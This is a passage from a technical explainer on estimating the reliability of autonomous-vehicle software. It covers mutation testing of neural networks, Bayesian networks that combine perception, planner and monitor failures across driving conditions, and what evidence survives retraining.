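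| Training images | Add noise or delete a share of them | Yes |
| Training settings | Lower the learning rate | Yes |
| Trained weights | Add random noise to some weights | No |
| Inputs or outputs during a test | Add rain to the camera image or delete a detection | No |

DeepCrime, a tool that plants defects before training, is arguably the most realistic option. Its 24 types of change come from 793 real defects, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). But it plants one change at a time, while the real defects in research collections often combine several. Changes to trained weights, the alternative, don't come from real defects and are less sensitive to test quality, according to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025).

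*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* used 86 real defects to compare DeepCrime with a tool that alters trained networks. It measured the chance that a test input exposing a planted defect would also expose the real one. DeepCrime had the highest median chance for 56 of the 86 real defects. The chance was typically above 50% for most of DeepCrime's types of change and about 60% for the best, while the best changes to trained networks reached about 50%. Both tools did worse on the 19 defects in data, which is discouraging for perception networks, where wrong labels and missing examples are a major concern.

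Even a high figure would not justify using planted defects to estimate the total number of defects, because Mills's estimator assumes that planted and real defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a planted defect causes failures in ten scenes, and a real one causes failures in the same ten and 490 others. Every scene that exposes the planted defect also exposes the real one, but the real one is far easier to find.

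More recent work has the same limitation. *TensorMutation* (2026), which aims to learn realistic changes to weights, selected 11 of DeepCrime's types of change. Of 67 real defects in training programs, 54 included at least one of the defect types that these changes imitate. This shows that the types are relevant, but not that the imitations cause failures similar to those from real defects. Many of the types are also basic training mistakes, such as a poor learning rate, which a vehicle developer would probably notice before release.

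Planted defects are still useful for finding gaps in a test suite. Suppose the invented team mislabels every wheelchair user in a copy of the training data, then trains five networks on that copy and five on the correctly labelled original. It trains several of each because results vary between training runs. If the tests can't distinguish the two groups, they probably contain too few wheelchair users. The team learns this even if nobody would ever make that labelling mistake.

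The team can also use planted errors to measure a monitor. If they delete 300 pedestrians from the perception network's output in simulation and the monitor responds correctly to 285, a uniform prior gives a 95% range of about 92–97% for its detection probability. Artificial errors are adequate for this as long as the resulting outputs and situations resemble those in real failures. That condition is easy to violate. If all 300 tests are in clear weather but the real network mostly fails in rain, which also affects the monitor's sensors, the estimate will be far too high. The team should test each condition separately and add rain to the inputs of both the network and the monitor.

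### Joining the parts in one network

The combined Bayesian network starts with the driving condition, which affects both the perception network's failure rate and the chance that the monitor misses an error. The planner's failure rate depends on the number of residual defects in the planner. The monitor checks for both perception and planner failures, and any it misses count as dangerous failures.

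The arrows from the driving condition matter because the monitor may fail in the same situations as the perception network. If the invented vehicle meets 100 demands an hour in every condition, 1 failure per 100,000 demands is 1 failure per 1,000 hours.

| Condition | Share of driving | Perception failures per 1,000 hours | Share the monitor misses | Dangerous failures per 1,000 hours of all driving |
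|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 90% | 1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| Rain | 9% | 10 | 20% | 0.180 |
| Construction zones | 1% | 100 | 10% | 0.100 |

These add up to 0.289 dangerous failures per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the average perception failure rate, 2.8 per 1,000 hours, by the monitor's average miss rate over all driving, 2.8%, would give only 0.078. The true figure is 3.7 times as high because rain and construction zones make both the perception network and the monitor less reliable.

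Now suppose that each of the 32 defects that the team expects in release 2's planner causes a dangerous proposal once in 20,000 hours on average, and the monitor misses 2% of these. That adds 0.032, for a total of 0.321. The network can now compare the team's options:

| Option | Dangerous failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Release without restrictions | 0.321 |
| Test until half the planner's defects are gone | about 0.305 |
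| Avoid rain | 0.152 |
| Avoid rain and construction zones | 0.042 |

In this example, restricting where and when the vehicle drives helps much more than testing the planner further. Even a perfect planner would remove only 0.032. The calculation assumes that the vehicle can avoid rain, but rain may begin during a trip.

The team can also use the network to decide what to measure next. If the monitor might miss anywhere from 10% to 30% of perception failures in rain, the total could be between 0.231 and 0.411. That 0.18 spread is more than five times the planner's whole contribution, so the team should test the monitor in rain before refining the defect count.

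Like weather, shared neural-network layers can cause several components to fail together. In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser built a Bayesian network for a perception system that detects objects, labels each part of an image, and estimates distances. They compared a design in which the three tasks share the first layers of a neural network with one in which each task has its own network. They took most of the probabilities from tests on recorded street scenes.

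In the shared design, one node represents what the network has failed to learn, and it affects all three tasks. According to the tables, object detection and distance estimation are each highly uncertain about 20% of the time. Both are highly uncertain at once 11% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. When noise makes distance estimation difficult, the probability that planning is highly uncertain is about 40% with shared layers and 31% with separate ones.

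Serban and colleagues give each task its own node for random disturbances, so their network can't represent heavy rain affecting all three tasks at once. A vehicle builder should add a common node for weather, which would reduce the apparent advantage of separate layers. The network also predicts uncertainty rather than failure. It counts a result as highly uncertain if its uncertainty exceeds the lowest value found among wrong answers. One wrong answer with low uncertainty can therefore cause many correct answers to be counted as highly uncertain, so the network's probabilities can't replace measured failure rates.

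To get from failures to accidents, the combined network should include how long errors last as well as how often they begin. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models road hazards that the vehicle may detect, overlook, or detect late. The model's states distinguish intersections from other roads, fast from slow driving, and braking from not braking. The values used in the paper imply that an overlooked hazard lasts on average about 0.8 seconds at high speed away from intersections, and 2.9 seconds at low speed through an intersection, before the vehicle detects it or has an accident. A perception error that lasts for one camera frame may be harmless, but the same error repeated for a second could be fatal.

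### What release 2 can inherit after retraining

Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair, and warn that evidence for a reliability claim is no longer valid once the model changes. They recommend documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects. Retraining can affect almost any output of a perception network, but other evidence in the combined network may still be valid. The table assumes that only the perception network has changed.

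| Quantity | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Shares of driving conditions | Keep them if the area, season and service are the same |
| Frequency of road hazards | Keep it unless the vehicle now drives differently |
| Number of residual defects in the planner | Keep the estimate |
| How often those defects cause failures | Check it again with the new network's outputs |
| Share of wrong labels | Keep it for data that haven't changed |
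| Perception failure rates | Measure them again in every condition |
| Chance of a new kind of perception failure | Estimate it again from the new network's failures |
| Monitor's response to a particular error | Keep it if the monitor and its inputs are the same |
| Share of the network's actual errors that the monitor misses | Measure it again |

The planner's failure rate needs another check because a retrained network may send it different inputs. For example, if the new network detects cyclists earlier, the planner may run code that it seldom used before. That code has the same number of defects, but they may now cause failures more often. In release 2 of the invented program, the planner has also changed, so the team must update the defect count for deleted code, new code and bad repairs before checking the failure rate.

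The monitor's two rows differ for a similar reason. Its response to a deleted pedestrian in a particular scene won't change if its code and inputs stay the same. But retraining the perception network may correct the errors that the monitor catches and leave the ones it misses. If the network's failures in rain fell by half but the monitor missed 40% of the remaining ones instead of 20%, the vehicle would be no safer in rain.

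Even when the old results are no longer useful, the team can replay the sensor data recorded on release 1's drives through the retrained network and measure the network's failure rate in each condition, provided the sensors are the same and the recordings weren't used in retraining. Replay can't show how other road users would have reacted if the vehicle had behaved differently, so the team also needs simulation and new driving.

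The old failure rates can still contribute to a prior if the team discounts them heavily. Suppose release 1's network failed 40 times in 400,000 demands in rain, and the retrained one fails once in 40,000. The new result alone gives an estimate of 2.5 failures per 100,000 demands. Adding the old data at full weight raises the estimate to 9.3, and adding it at a tenth of its weight raises it to 6.3. If the rate hadn't changed, the new test would have a 9% chance of producing at most one failure, so the result is only weak evidence of an improvement. The team should run the combined network with each of the three estimates and test more in rain if they lead to different decisions.
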